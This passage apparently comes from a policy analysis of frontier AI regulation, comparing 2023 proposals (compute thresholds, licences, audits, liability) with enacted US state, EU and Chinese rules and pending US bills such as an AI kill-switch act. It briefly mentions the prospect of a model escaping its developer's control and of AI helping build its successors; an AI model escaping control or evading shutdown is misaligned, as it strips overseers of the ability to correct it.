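| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by pausing all covered development | In committee in both chambers |
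| National AI Charter Act | AI companies, undefined | Yes, by refusing a charter or a high-risk release | Outline only |

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to outsiders. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, which would have been exempt on both grounds.

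Two proposals on the left revive the strongest ideas of 2023. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt the training of covered models until a new department had staff and safety rules. Its threshold is ten times Miotti's ceiling but below the compute used for GPT-4. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would license companies much as the government licenses national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress to approve its charter and would have to renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release. Jayapal's plan is the closest proposal to CAIP's permits in the current debate, but she has not introduced it as a bill.

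### After the November elections

The Democrats' victory changed these bills' prospects more than their contents. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at a minimum of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would therefore need at least 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, or fewer in the House if they won the undecided seats there.

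Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The original bill, aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, would have stopped states from adding obligations in the areas it covered. Her new outline, published on 19 November, would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. It would also add reporting and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Keeping stricter state laws may please Democrats like Lieu, who has said he would reject a federal law that limits what states can do, but it removes much of the reason for Republicans to support the bill.

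On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to push for frontier safety rules, but considers the scope and timing of those rules uncertain while a Republican is president.

### Why disclosure passed and permission did not

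CSIS gives most weight to the companies' objections. Legislators kept duties that leading developers already accepted, such as publishing a safety plan, and dropped those that gave outsiders a say. New York's bill originally required developers to withhold models that posed too much risk and to hire outside auditors, but neither requirement survived. In California, legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. After SB 53 became law, the New York bill and a Massachusetts one quickly became more like it, which CSIS describes as a possible lock-in effect.

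Industry opposition does not always win, as Illinois shows. It also does not explain the outcome in the European Union. CSIS says member governments there were reluctant to regulate frontier developers from the beginning, and even the strongest supporters of regulation never considered a compulsory shutdown power. Lawmakers chose broad duties and a flexible code partly because the technology was so new.

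That suggests a second explanation, that governments could not yet measure what a licence would have to test. Khan considers disclosure the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to enact because companies already publish such reports. There is no agreed method of testing for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. China's experience fits this explanation. Its regulators can run an approval system because they know which answers they want a chatbot to refuse, but nobody has an equivalent list for judging whether a model might escape its developer's control.

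But missing tests cannot fully explain which designs became law either. New York's abandoned rule would have left the judgement to developers, so it needed no official test. Industry opposition better explains why New York dropped it.

Trump's election is the most familiar explanation for the lack of strong regulation, but it accounts for only part of it. It explains the loss of Biden's reporting rule and the lack of any federal replacement, since Trump's administration has threatened to sue states over their AI laws and to withhold federal money. But a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 while Biden was still president.

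The voluntary June order and the proposals to halt dangerous models suggest that a frightening event can move governments somewhat closer to requiring permission. So far, governments have moved mainly towards the power to stop models already known to be dangerous, which needs less advance testing and gives companies less reason to object.

| Design | Form proposed in 2023 | Enacted form | What was lost |
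|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Possible exemption below 10^26 FLOP (Anderljung and colleagues); ban above 10^24 (Miotti) | 10^25 in the EU; 10^26 in American state laws, usually with a revenue test | The ban, and coverage of cheap but capable models |
| Registration | Training runs reported in advance (Anthropic); a confidential register of models (Hadfield and colleagues) | Notification in the EU; disclosure statements filed with the state in New York | Compulsory federal reports on American training runs |
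| Customer checks | Identity checks on large buyers of compute (Egan and Heim; Future of Life Institute) | Export rules aimed mainly at China | Checks on American customers, and any general duty on cloud companies |
| Outside certificates | An auditor's approval before release (Future of Life Institute) | Compulsory evaluation in Illinois; a voluntary code in the EU | The auditor's power to keep a model off the market |
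| Licence to train | Approval of large runs (Future of Life Institute); permits (Center for AI Policy) | None | The whole design |
| Licence to release | Approval against safety standards (Anderljung and colleagues) | China's approval of public chatbots; the EU's power to withdraw a model after release | Approval in advance for catastrophic risks |
| Liability | Strict liability, in some or all cases (Future of Life Institute; Center for AI Policy) | EU liability for defective software; fines for breaking disclosure laws | Payment for harm without proof of a defect |
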